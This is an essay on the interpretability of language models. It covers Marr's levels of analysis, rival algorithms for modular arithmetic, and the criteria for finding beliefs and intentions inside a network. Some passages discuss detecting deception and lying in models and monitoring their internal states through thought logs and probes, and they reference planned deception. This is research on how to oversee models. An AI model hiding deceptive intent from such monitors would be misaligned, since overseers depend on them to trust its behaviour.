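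Knowing what a network computes can also guide the search for its algorithm. Networks trained on modular multiplication had seemed much harder to interpret because they appeared to use nearly every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to an analysis designed for addition. A Fourier transform suited to multiplication leaves only a few frequencies, and the network turns out to convert multiplication into addition. With a modulus of 5, for instance, 3 is 2³ (8 leaves a remainder of 3) and 4 is 2², so 3 × 4 is 2⁵. The powers of 2 repeat every four steps, so 2⁵ equals 2¹, and the answer is 2. The network can therefore multiply by adding exponents on a clock with four positions.

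### The same answers by a different route

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of network on the same task with a modulus of 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed to weight every token equally. Both learned the task perfectly. Zhong and colleagues call the algorithm described above the Clock, and argue that the network with fixed attention uses a different one, which they call the Pizza.

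The Pizza averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. With a modulus of 5, the average of 3 and 4 lies at 252°. The average of 1 and 1 lies opposite, at 72°, and the average of 0 and 2 also lies at 72° but much nearer the centre. All three pairs sum to 2, and their averages fall on one line through the centre. The network only has to identify which line the average is on. This requires absolute values, which feed-forward layers compute easily, whereas the Clock requires multiplication.

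The Pizza's score for a candidate is |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The first factor, which the Clock's score lacks, is the average's distance from the centre. It is the same for every candidate, so it changes the margin between candidates but not which one scores highest. For 1 + 1, 3 + 4 and 0 + 2, the Clock scores the right answer 1 each time, while the Pizza scores it 1, 0.81 and 0.31. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula explained 75%.

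If this is right, nobody could tell from the answers alone which algorithm a network uses. Researchers who compare language models with people face the same problem. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to commentaries on what language models can teach linguists, reports several commentators' warning that a model can match human behaviour without processing sentences as people do.

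Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later disputed that the two networks use different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they examined hundreds of networks, along with two that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both kinds, the inputs to the feed-forward neurons formed the flat disc expected from the Pizza. They conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". But the networks that Zhong and colleagues compared do differ in how much the right answer's score depends on *a* − *b*. On a scale from 0 (entirely) to 1 (not at all), one scored 0.17 and the other 0.85.

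*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) treats the Clock and the Pizza as versions of one more abstract algorithm. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the network picks the candidate that the groups agree on. In the exact version of this method, a number below 91 must be 10 if it leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The paper compares the variants to programs that run the same search procedure but store their data differently.

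Whether two networks share an algorithm therefore depends on how detailed the description of the algorithm is. The network that Nanda and colleagues trained is a less disputable case. Early in training it answered the training pairs from memory, and later it used trigonometry to answer them. It answered those pairs correctly both times, so the change was visible only in its answers to new pairs.

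### Methods and findings at each level

Several groups have used Marr's levels to organise methods for studying language models. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) pairs each level with methods from cognitive science or neuroscience.

| Level | Methods | Example of a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Compare behaviour with what the training objective or an ideal solution predicts | GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but 17% when it was 29, a rarer number in text |
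| Algorithmic | Infer representations and processes from errors, similarity judgments and word associations | GPT-3, like people, judged musical notes an octave apart to be more similar than some notes that are closer together |
| Implementation | Patch activations, train sparse autoencoders, analyse the geometry of activations | Induction heads, which look for earlier repetitions, help models learn from examples in a prompt |

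Ku and colleagues' algorithmic methods need no access to a model's internals, which is useful when a company keeps the weights private. GPT-4 warned against stereotypes when asked directly whether women are poor managers. But when researchers asked it to match words with names, it often paired "Julia" with "home" and "wedding", and "Ben" with "office" and "salary". Such results show that an association affects the output, but they can identify an algorithm only when rival algorithms would produce different behaviour. The Clock and the Pizza, for example, give the same answers but different scores.

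*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) uses four levels to explain how a model recalls that Paris is the capital of France. The computational task is to take a subject and a relation ("France", "capital") and return the attribute that completes the fact. One possible algorithm raises the scores of everything associated with France, with capitals, and with the two together, then adds the scores and picks the highest total.

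Vilas and colleagues add a level for primitives, the basic operations from which the algorithm is built. The candidate primitive here is a memory made of paired vectors, in which one vector detects a pattern such as "France" and its partner adds the associated information. At the implementation level, feed-forward or attention layers could serve as this memory. Vilas and colleagues complain that many studies establish a component's relevance without working out its role.

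The frameworks assign some methods to different levels. Ku and colleagues put sparse autoencoders and the geometry of activations at the implementation level, while *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) puts them at the algorithmic level, along with probes. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) associates mechanistic interpretability mainly with implementation, but predicts that it will converge with prompting experiments at the algorithmic level.

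Much of this disagreement arises because "feature" can mean either a direction in activation space or what that direction represents. The direction is a vehicle, so finding one is a discovery about implementation. What it represents and which steps use it are questions about the algorithm, which a sparse autoencoder or a probe cannot answer on its own. The difference matters for deception, which *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* analyzes at all three levels. An auditor who treats a successful probe as an algorithmic finding may wrongly think they know how a model deceives.

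### Where one level ends and the next begins

In *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, Angelou (2025) finds Marr's scheme useful for language models but calls it a "leaky abstraction", because researchers usually have to choose where to draw the line between levels and argue for that choice.

One such choice is whether "implementation" refers to a network's weights or to the chips that run it. Ku and colleagues mean the weights and artificial neurons. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes a framework for assessing whether AI could be conscious, follows Marr more literally and gives Python code running on a MacBook as an example. A good argument for the chips is that the same weights, like the same algorithm, can run on many kinds of hardware. But the weights also implement something, since the trigonometry in Nanda and colleagues' network could have used different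 neurons, and a description of the trigonometry doesn't specify which ones it used.

Vilas and colleagues point out that an older version of the scheme, published by Marr and Tomaso Poggio in 1976, had four levels. Between the algorithm and the hardware was the level "at which an algorithm is committed to particular mechanisms". Weights and attention heads fit at this level, so they don't have to be classed as either algorithm or hardware, while chips belong to the hardware level below. Most interpretability research concerns this intermediate level, which later versions of the scheme dropped, and this helps to explain why researchers cannot agree on what to call it.

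Researchers must also choose what to count as a language model's goal. Ku and colleagues start from the training objective because developers define it explicitly. But later training and users' prompts give a chatbot tasks besides predicting text.

The choice of task affects which level explains a mistake. If GPT-4's task is to count letters for a user, its poor performance on lists of 29 letters is a failure, and its algorithm explains it. If its task is to predict text, Ku and colleagues can explain its preference for common numbers by the training objective, though the objective alone doesn't predict this preference. A perfect predictor would also write "29" after a list of 29 letters, at least in text where people count correctly. Common numbers have an advantage only if the model is unsure of its count, so the explanation also requires a claim about its algorithm.

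"It predicts the next token" is also incomplete as an account of the computational level. According to *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026), such an account has to state the system's goal, why that goal is appropriate for the system, and the logic of the strategy for reaching it. The paper criticizes researchers who study human reading for measuring how unexpected a word is with probabilities from whichever language model best fits their data. This amounts to choosing a particular algorithm, and it does not explain why readers would compute those probabilities at all.

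The people who use a chatbot are part of the reason for its computations. Vilas and colleagues, for example, explain factual recall partly by a setting in which users expect true answers. The counting errors are a good reason to also treat text prediction as a goal. A researcher can defend either goal but has to say which one an explanation assumes.

### Levels as parts within parts

Neuroscientists also describe molecules, cells and brain regions as levels, but these are not Marr's levels. Carl Craver, who proposed the mutual manipulability test, calls them levels of mechanisms. A component is at a lower level than a mechanism if it is one of the parts whose organised activities make up what the mechanism does. In GPT-2 small, the choice between "Mary" and "John" is at the top, the S-inhibition heads are one level down, and the operations inside each head are below that.

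Moving down Craver's levels leads to smaller parts, while Marr's levels are different descriptions of the same thing. Researchers can therefore ask all of Marr's questions about a part of any size. For example, an S-inhibition head turns attention away from the repeated name, does so largely by passing on the name's location, and uses particular weights to do this. Vilas and colleagues make the same point when they call levels of explanation and levels of neural organisation "orthogonal".

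Dividing a network into the whole, its circuits and its neurons is different from dividing its explanation into computational, algorithmic and implementation levels, though the two are easily confused. Many implementations can run the same algorithm, so a change to the implementation alone leaves the algorithm intact. For example, moving Nanda and colleagues' network to a different chip leaves its outputs the same, apart from tiny rounding differences. But changes to neurons can disrupt the algorithm itself. Removing the five key frequencies from the network's activations takes out working parts of the mechanism, and the network then does no better than chance. An auditor who equated neurons with the implementation level might dismiss a neuron that helps to produce a dangerous behaviour as a mere detail of implementation.

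The same confusion can lead researchers to think they have found an algorithm when they have only found a smaller part. Researchers had located factual information in the middle feed-forward layers of a GPT model, which suggested that those layers were the place to edit a fact. Hase and colleagues found that the location of the information did not reliably predict where an edit would work. Vilas and colleagues suggest that researchers may have been wrong about what operation those layers perform.

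## The case for finding beliefs and intentions inside the model

Suppose researchers monitoring an AI system find its features for "kill" and "humans" active at the same time. The system could be representing the instruction to kill humans or the instruction not to, since both contain the same two concepts. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers uses this example to argue that researchers need to know both which concepts a model is using and how they combine into propositions, which can be true or false.

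Knowing which proposition an AI system represents is not enough to tell us the system's attitude to it. If a lender's AI system represents that banks often refuse loans to people from a certain group, this may be a fact the system has learned or an outcome it is trying to bring about. Belief, desire, intention, supposition and credence (a degree of belief) are different attitudes a system can take to the same proposition. Chalmers calls the attempt to recover both the proposition and the attitude "propositional interpretability".

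Representationalists expect to find beliefs, desires and intentions as states inside the model. Friedman and Duede (2026) criticise this approach in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. They describe its method as listing the properties that make a state a belief, a desire or an intention, then checking whether some state inside the model has the properties on exactly one list. Goldstein and Levinstein also require a system with beliefs and desires to be disposed to act on them. They consider the evidence for internal representations strong but the evidence about action inconclusive, because a model's outputs may not be stable enough to count as pursuing goals.

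### Logging a system's thoughts

Chalmers proposes a "thought logging" system as a long-term goal for this research. The system would record another AI system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might show the goal of winning, then a judgment, with credence 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move. A fuller log would also link each attitude to the reasons for it and the mechanism behind it.

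The idea resembles a thought experiment by David Lewis, who asked in 1974 how someone who knew every physical fact about a man called Karl could work out Karl's beliefs and desires. Nobody has known that much about a brain, but researchers come much closer with a neural network.

A complete log of attitudes is impossible, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes infinitely many other things, such as that it is raining or snowing. One of Chalmers's solutions is to log only occurrent attitudes, which are active at the time, and leave out dispositional ones, which are stored. For example, a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is dispositional. In a neural network, activations would encode occurrent attitudes and weights would encode dispositional ones. A log of activations might therefore show a model planning a deception, but it would miss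 a goal that the current conversation hadn't triggered.

Chalmers avoids the dispute about whether AI systems have minds by defining generalised propositional attitudes, which a system can have without a mind. A thermostat represents that the room is at 60 degrees and aims for 70, whether or not it believes or desires anything. The category also includes representations unlike sentences, such as a mouse's internal map of its surroundings, because maps can also be accurate or inaccurate. A state that works like a goal may matter as much as a genuine desire for predicting what a system will do.

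### How close the existing methods come

Probes can already detect some propositions. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) used probes on the activations of a network trained on descriptions of a miniature world to tell whether, for example, the key was in the chest. Feng and colleagues (2024) trained one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to match the names with the countries. Together, the probes could recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". The third probe works because, when a model connects two concepts, their vectors share values in a particular part of activation space.

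The main limitation is that, to train the probes, researchers have to choose the propositions in advance and know which are true. This also restricts probing to belief-like states, since researchers have no independent record of a model's goals to use as labels. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, report that there is still no established method for attributing goals to AI agents. They propose combining behaviour with evidence from internal representations, and test this on a language model navigating a grid.

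Researchers can use sparse autoencoders without a list of propositions. The largest one Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million items, of which about 100 were active at a time, so researchers could in principle record the active items throughout a conversation. But fewer than half of the items seemed interpretable, and Claude itself did the interpreting. Chalmers also points out that an item active when the model flatters someone need not be a concept of flattery, since people can flatter without thinking about flattery. The method is also better suited to finding concepts than whole propositions, which is a major limitation. A log containing "Australia" and "hot" would not show whether the model was representing Australia as hot, although probes like those of Feng and colleagues might eventually show how the concepts are connected.

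The reasoning that many models write out before answering is already in sentences, and it sometimes states goals and probabilities, but it may not match what happens inside the model. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that models often gave false reasons for their answers, and even accurate reasoning may leave out much of what influenced the result. Some systems also answer without writing out any reasoning. When a system does write it out, researchers can at least look in the activations for the specific propositions it contains.

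Chalmers expects the project to take decades. In the meantime, researchers who find a promising internal state need a way to decide whether it is a belief.

### Four criteria for a belief

Economists can find out how strongly a person believes something by paying for accurate forecasts. In one scheme, a person announces a probability *x* for some event and receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if it happens and 1 − *x*² dollars if it doesn't. Someone whose real credence is *p* can expect to receive

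*p*[1 − (1 − *x*)²] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *x*²)

The average payment is greatest when *x* equals *p*, so the best strategy is to report one's credence honestly. Someone with a credence of 0.7 earns 79 cents on average by announcing 0.7, but only 70 cents by announcing 1.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model can't collect money from a bet and might not care about it. They also thought that models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs. This reason has weakened now that models use search engines, write code and send e-mails. They therefore propose looking for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false, or as more or less likely, and that the model uses to decide what to output. Such a state is belief-like to the extent that it meets four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

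Accuracy requires that what researchers decode from the state is mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer, because beliefs are supposed to explain a model's success and false beliefs rarely lead to success. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where it makes sense to start with simple topics like whether it is raining before moving to harder ones like monetary policy. They considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, but it is hard to say which false beliefs would be reasonable for a model trained on most of the internet.

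A probe's accuracy alone can't show that it has found a belief. The facts researchers can test it on are also easy to check online and accepted by most Westerners, so the probe could be detecting either of those properties instead. Researchers also can't measure accuracy on disputed questions, where they often most want to know what a model thinks.

Coherence requires the decoded beliefs to fit together. If a probe gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give "Paris is not in France" about 0.1. The probe should also work on combinations of sentences, and give the same answer for "the cup is to the right of the dog" as for "the dog is to the left of the cup". Otherwise, researchers would be measuring the wording rather than what the model believed about the cup. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky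 Way is even or odd, but the two probabilities should still add up to 1. However, a consistent work of fiction is also coherent, so a state that tracked what is true in some imaginary world would pass.

Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across topics. If it does, researchers can train a probe on geography, where they know the answers, and use it to find out what a model believes about a job applicant. A state would fail this criterion if its direction for truth were reversed for some topics. The criterion reflects what researchers need more than what beliefs are, since a person whose brain stored faces and sums in different ways would still have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein largely accept this. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, and say that a model that tracked truth differently for different topics would have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation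 of belief.

Use requires the state to guide the model's output in the way a belief would. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain, and researchers then shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true towards false. If the model now recommends a newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the belief. Use is harder to establish for beliefs than for grammatical number, where Harding's test predicts a particular wrong verb form. True beliefs would help a model whether its goal was to inform or to deceive, but its outputs would differ. Without knowing a model's goals, researchers can often predict only that false beliefs will make it worse at whatever it is doing.

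The four criteria are more convincing together. The accuracy criterion rules out fiction, and the use criterion rules out information that a probe can recover but the model ignores. A state that tracked what most people accept could still do well on all four, so the test questions need to include popular misconceptions that the model has likely seen corrected.

Herrmann and Levinstein treat all four criteria as matters of degree. People's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either, but they are coherent enough for the concept of belief to be useful. Results for truth probes are mixed, and some early probes failed on sentences containing "not".

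### Testing for intentions

Iwan Williams applies the same approach to intentions in *Intention-like representations in language models?* and explains the results in an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, *#26 Iwan Williams*. Williams takes five properties that philosophers associate with intentions, drawing heavily on Michael Bratman's work, and looks for them in two kinds of internal state.

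One kind is the function vector. A model that reads "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up" will usually continue with "down", so something inside it must pick up the task from the examples. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2024) found a compact vector that represents the task. They identified the attention heads that mattered most to a task, averaged each head's output over many examples, and added the averages. When they inserted the antonym vector while a model was processing "common", with no examples in the prompt, the model answered "rare".

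The other kind is a feature that promotes a particular output. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was active at the end of the first line, before Claude began the second. This feature made "rabbit" more likely as the last word and influenced the words leading up to it.

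| Property | Example in a person | Evidence from the models | How far the models have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive function | Intending to put beer in the fridge, as opposed to believing there is some | Inserting the antonym vector makes a model produce antonyms | Largely, but this depends on the meaning of "function" |
| Distant content | Intending to retire in 30 years | Some states concern output at least ten tokens ahead | To a small degree |
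| Abstraction | Intending to get a well-paid job, without having chosen which | One vector covers antonyms in general | Largely |
| Commitment | Settling on one holiday when several appeal | Features for rival rhymes stay active together | Mostly not |
| Planning | Buying a ticket because of the holiday | The planned rhyme shapes the words before it | Largely, in the rhyming case |

If a state's function is what it does in the system, the experiment with "common" is good evidence that function vectors have a directive function. On a stricter view, like the one behind teleosemantic theories, a state has this function only if training preserved it because it directs output. Pre-training scores a model's predictions of existing text, so the ability to steer the model's own writing might be a side effect. Reinforcement learning rewards text the model has written, so it can preserve states because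 they steer that writing. The case for states with a directive function is therefore stronger for chatbots trained this way than for models with only pre-training. Williams also notes that a model may activate these states while reading a prompt, when they may do more to describe the text than to direct what comes next.

The evidence for abstraction has become weaker. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice questions, and found that the two vectors were nearly at right angles. Someone who intends to name an antonym has much the same intention in either format, but the vector that drives a model's behaviour may represent something more specific, such as answering this kind of question with an antonym. Opiełka and colleagues also found other vectors that were more stable across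 formats, so models may have abstract concepts even if their function vectors are less abstract than they first appeared.

On planning, Williams cites evidence that models connect ends to means. A feature for producing a rhyme with "it" activates the feature for "rabbit", much as the intention to go on holiday leads to the intention to buy a ticket. Later studies disagree about how common such planning is. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar (2026) added a vector at the end of a poem's first line and changed both the later rhyme and the words leading up to it, even in models with a billion parameters. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could decode the coming rhyme from activations at the end of the first line in three families of models. But when they patched activations, they found that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on that information.

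The two methods may measure different things. Adding a vector shows that a model can follow a plan inserted at that point, while patching tests whether the model's ordinary rhymes depend on what is stored there. Ma and Rui's result is therefore more relevant to whether a model forms such plans by itself, though a model could store its plan somewhere they did not patch.

Commitment is the property models most clearly lack. A person may want to visit Denmark, Thailand and the United States, but intending to take a single holiday in one of them rules out the others. In Claude, features for "habit" and "grab it" were active alongside "rabbit", and all of them influenced the words that followed. Williams told the AITEC Philosophy Podcast that researchers might find another state that settles the choice, but suspects that the lack of commitment is more fundamental, because these networks always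 have many features active at once and a bias towards one outcome is often good enough. Friedman and Duede reply that people keep fallback plans too.

Williams also mentions that a model might end the poem differently if researchers ran it ten times. This is weaker evidence than the rival features, because a person who made the same decision ten times might also choose differently. Commitment might come from the text, since few endings fit once Claude has written "His hunger was like a starving", whatever features were active earlier. An internal state that doesn't commit the model to anything could then still be part of a larger process that does.

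Williams concludes that these states are like intentions in some respects but not in others, and that this description may be more informative than a yes or no answer. Safety researchers can use it too. If a monitor detected that "rabbit" was active, they could make a good guess about how the poem would end, but they would be overconfident if they treated it as a settled decision.

### What lying and deceiving require

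Detecting lies and deception is one of the main practical reasons to look for beliefs and intentions inside a model. By the standard definitions, which Williams and colleagues use, to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief, and to lie is to assert something one does not believe. Deception does not require a lie, since a footballer can deceive an opponent by feinting, without asserting anything. A lie also fails to deceive if nobody believes it.

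Deception requires intention, because a person who misleads someone by accident has not deceived them. Lying requires a speaker that has beliefs and could have spoken in line with them. If lacking the relevant belief were enough, a machine that strung words together at random would lie whenever it produced a false sentence.

Lying also presupposes intention indirectly, since a lie is an assertion and, on a traditional view, an assertion is an attempt to make the listener believe something. Philosophers disagree about whether chatbots can assert anything in this sense. In a paper listed on PhilPeople, Williams and Tim Bayne argue for an intermediate category, "proto-assertion".

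These requirements explain why honest mistakes and falsehoods in jokes, metaphors, fiction and role play aren't lies. A detector that responded to every false sentence would flag short stories, so a thought log would be more useful. For example, Gemma answered that BMW makes the Volvo B58, although a probe could recover the correct answer, Volvo Buses, from its activations. To classify this as a lie, we would need the log to show that Gemma judged that Volvo Buses makes the B58 and intended to make the user believe otherwise. Gekhman and colleagues found some evidence of the judgment but did not test for the intention, so an ordinary error remains the simpler explanation.

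Some people would rather weaken the definitions. They might say that a model deceives people if it keeps giving misleading answers in situations where users predictably misunderstand them, whatever is going on inside it. This definition could suit a regulator, who could apply it without first settling whether the model has intentions. But it wouldn't help researchers detect deception from a model's internals, because it makes those internals irrelevant to whether the model has deceived anyone.

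### Whether networks have separate beliefs at all

Patricia and Paul Churchland have long argued that belief and desire are crude categories from folk psychology, the everyday framework people use to explain one another. They are eliminativists, meaning they want science to discard this framework. Their argument looks even stronger for AI systems, which work very differently from people.

Chalmers accepts that researchers may have to replace "belief" and "desire" with more precise categories, but thinks that something like goals and models of the world will survive. A description of a network's computations might predict its output more reliably than one in terms of beliefs and goals, but people might not be able to follow it, and it wouldn't give the system's reasons or show what different actions with the same goal have in common. Chalmers also expects AI systems to follow at least one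 principle of folk psychology, that a system tends to do what it believes will bring about what it desires, because this is part of what "belief" and "desire" mean.

This reply works for generalised attitudes partly because they require so little. A thermostat has them, so finding them in a chatbot wouldn't show that it could lie. Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria are a better answer to the Churchlands because a network could fail to meet them. If no state in a model came close to meeting all four criteria, Herrmann and Levinstein would agree that talking about the model's beliefs was not very helpful. Experiments can therefore help settle whether folk psychology applies to a particular network.

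William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon raised a more specific objection in 1990. Folk psychology treats beliefs as separate causes of behavior. Someone might have two beliefs that would each explain why they went to the office, but act on only one of them. In a neural network, learning one more fact can slightly change many weights, and the same weights help produce answers about many other facts. If so, researchers could not identify any part of the network as one particular belief, or say that it was active while another belief was not.

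Experiments that edit facts are some evidence that language models store facts separately. Meng and colleagues (2022) located the layers of a language model that mattered most for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" and changed them so that the model answered "Rome". The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as someone with that belief would. But when the prompt was "Rome has a tower called", it didn't answer "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers concludes that the method isn't revealing a robust representation of the fact. Researchers can also give a network a new association without finding where it kept the old one, so a successful edit doesn't show that the original fact was stored separately.

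The evidence for separate states is better in the activations. Changing one square in Othello-GPT's representation of the board made its moves fit a board that differed only in that square. Replacing Claude's activity for Texas with activity for California changed the capital it named from Austin to Sacramento. Chalmers argues that a system can have propositional attitudes without being built around them, and these results suggest how that could be true. The weights may contain no separate beliefs, even though the activations produced by a particular prompt contain states distinct enough for researchers to change one and predict the result. Ramsey, Stich and Garon's objection is therefore strongest against dispositional beliefs, and a log of occurrent judgments could still be possible even if the objection holds for those beliefs.

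## The case for reading beliefs from behaviour

Ramsey, Stich and Garon's objection matters only if a belief has to be a separate state inside the believer. Interpretationists deny this and attribute beliefs on the basis of behaviour instead. On their view, failing to find separate beliefs inside a network would give researchers no reason to conclude that it believes nothing.

### Dennett's intentional stance

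Dennett (1981) argues in *True Believers* that beliefs are objective, but that the only way to detect them is to try a certain method of prediction and see how well it works. This position takes something from each of two views: that having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact that observers can only guess at, and that it is like having style, which depends partly on who is judging.

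Dennett calls this method the intentional stance and contrasts it with two others. In the physical stance, one predicts from what things are made of, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the design stance, one predicts from what a thing is for, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring at seven because it is set for seven. In the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expects it to act accordingly. A chess player does this when expecting a computer to leave a knight alone because taking it would lose the computer a rook. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour can be predicted this way, reliably and in great variety, is a believer in the full sense.

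One objection to the intentional stance is that it works on anything. We could explain why a lectern stays where it is by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. Dennett replies that this gives us no new predictions, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs to fit.

A harder objection, from Robert Nozick, is that Martians who could predict every human movement from physics would have no use for the intentional stance, so perhaps people are believers only to less clever observers. Dennett answers that the Martians would miss a real pattern. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless finger movements and tones of voice, all with the same effect on the market, and only a description in terms of beliefs and desires captures what they have in common. Researchers who have a network's weights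 are in the Martians' position, since they can calculate its every output without noticing any such pattern.

Dennett distinguished this pattern in behaviour from a second possible pattern, in which structures in the brain match a person's beliefs one by one. He considered the first beyond doubt and the second plausible but unproven. Internals still matter on this account. A simple thermostat could also control the water level in a tank, so little about its states makes them about temperature. If engineers gave it eyes, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel, it would become very hard to use for anything except heating a room. Such versatile behaviour requires a complicated interior, so the behavioural criterion is more demanding than it looks.

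In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) group interpretationism with a form of dispositionalism, on which believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. Neither view requires a particular internal structure. They apply both views to a program built around GPT-3.5 that controlled a character in a simulated town and had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character invited every resident and asked what activities they would like, which is hard to explain without mentioning the party. This is an easy case, though, because the program also stored the goal as an English sentence in its files, so a representationalist could find it too.

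### Behaviour alone, or every physical fact

In 1973 Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out a speaker's beliefs, desires and meanings from scratch, using only the speaker's behaviour. He called this task radical interpretation. In reply, Lewis (1974) allowed the interpreter every physical fact about a speaker named Karl, including the charges of his particles, his physical history, and what would have happened to him in other circumstances. The interpreter may therefore look inside Karl's head. Chalmers adds a third version for AI, computational interpretation, which starts from a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history.

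The more restricted the evidence, the more interpretations fit it. If Karl leaves his umbrella at home, he may expect dry weather, or he may expect rain and enjoy getting wet. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the tradition behind Davidson's project holds that no way of assigning beliefs and meanings is uniquely correct. Dennett accepts that two interpretations might predict someone equally well, and that there would then be no further fact about which was right. But he thinks this hardly ever matters for creatures as complicated as people.

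In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) later called the original problem too individualistic because it treated Karl as if there were no others of his kind. Interpreters of a language model have an advantage here over interpreters of people, because they can run exact copies of the model from the same starting state in thousands of situations.

### Believing a claim and accepting it

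Friedman and Duede defend the study of behaviour without adopting interpretationism. They largely set aside whether models have mental states and ask which methods best answer practical questions, such as when to trust a model. Their main objection to probes relies on the distinction between belief and acceptance that the philosopher Michael Bratman drew in 1992. Accepting a claim means treating it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A defence lawyer might accept in court that a client is innocent but refuse to lend that client money.

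Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with the stakes. Someone who saw the lawyer only in court couldn't tell whether the lawyer believed the claim or only accepted it. Friedman and Duede think probes have the same limitation. A state of acceptance would affect a model's output, occur across topics and fit fairly well with the model's other states, so it could do well on Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria without being a belief. Training a probe on sentences labelled true or false provides no data on how the model treats those sentences when the stakes change.

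This is a good argument against relying on a probe trained in one setting, but it doesn't favour behaviour over internals. Researchers could vary the stakes and read the probe each time. Friedman and Duede allow for something like this, though they say designing the dataset would be a research task in itself.

Behavioural tests also have trouble distinguishing belief from acceptance. A person who is 95% sure that a frozen lake will hold might walk across it alone but refuse to take children along. The person's belief is the same in both cases, and only the harm from being wrong differs. To distinguish this from acceptance, a researcher needs to know how much higher stakes should change someone's behaviour when their degree of belief stays the same.

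Friedman and Duede similarly object to treating Claude's rival rhymes as a sign that it lacked commitment. People who have settled on a plan often let a fallback influence how they carry it out, as when a traveller buys a refundable ticket to keep another option open. The comparison shows that the rivals' influence doesn't rule out commitment, but not that Claude was committed. A traveller with a refundable ticket has already decided and would need a reason to reconsider, and nobody has shown that Claude's "rabbit" feature works that way.

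### The precedent from neuroscience

Friedman and Duede model their argument on a dispute in neuroscience. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues complained that new tools for recording and controlling neurons had made behaviour an afterthought. They argued that switching a circuit on or off can show that it causes a behaviour without explaining how the brain produces that behaviour.

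One of their examples is the weakly electric fish, which finds objects in the dark by sensing distortions in the electric field it generates. When two of these fish meet and their fields have the same frequency, they change frequency to avoid jamming each other. Researchers discovered this by playing a slightly altered copy of a fish's own field back to it, then traced the circuit responsible, from sensory input to movement. For years afterwards, researchers typically studied the fish by applying distortions across its whole body.

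But a fish interprets a distortion across its whole body as a signal from another fish, while prey distorts only a small patch of the field. Researchers fully understood this only after they tracked hunting fish in three dimensions and calculated the signals that reached the brain. When they applied small, local distortions, they found a filtering system in the hindbrain that the earlier experiments had missed.

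An interpretability researcher could make the same mistake by studying a model only with short true-or-false sentences, which may not engage whatever the model uses when it advises someone or carries out a task. Krakauer and colleagues also discuss mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another monkey perform it. Some researchers concluded that the watching monkey understands the other's intention, but Krakauer and colleagues object that no separate behavioural experiment had shown this understanding. A claim to have found a "truth direction" in a network likewise needs independent behavioural evidence.

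The precedent supports studying behaviour before internals, but not instead of them. Researchers learned from the work on hunting which signals to use, but they still had to look in the hindbrain to find the filter. Krakauer and colleagues call for a "more pluralistic" neuroscience and say that behavioural research should come first "for the most part".

### The behavioural tests that Friedman and Duede propose

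Friedman and Duede consider conversation a language model's natural environment. They suggest varying the model's training and standing instructions, the type of prompt, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it has access to. They also suggest recording the model's behaviour, including what it writes and which tools it uses.

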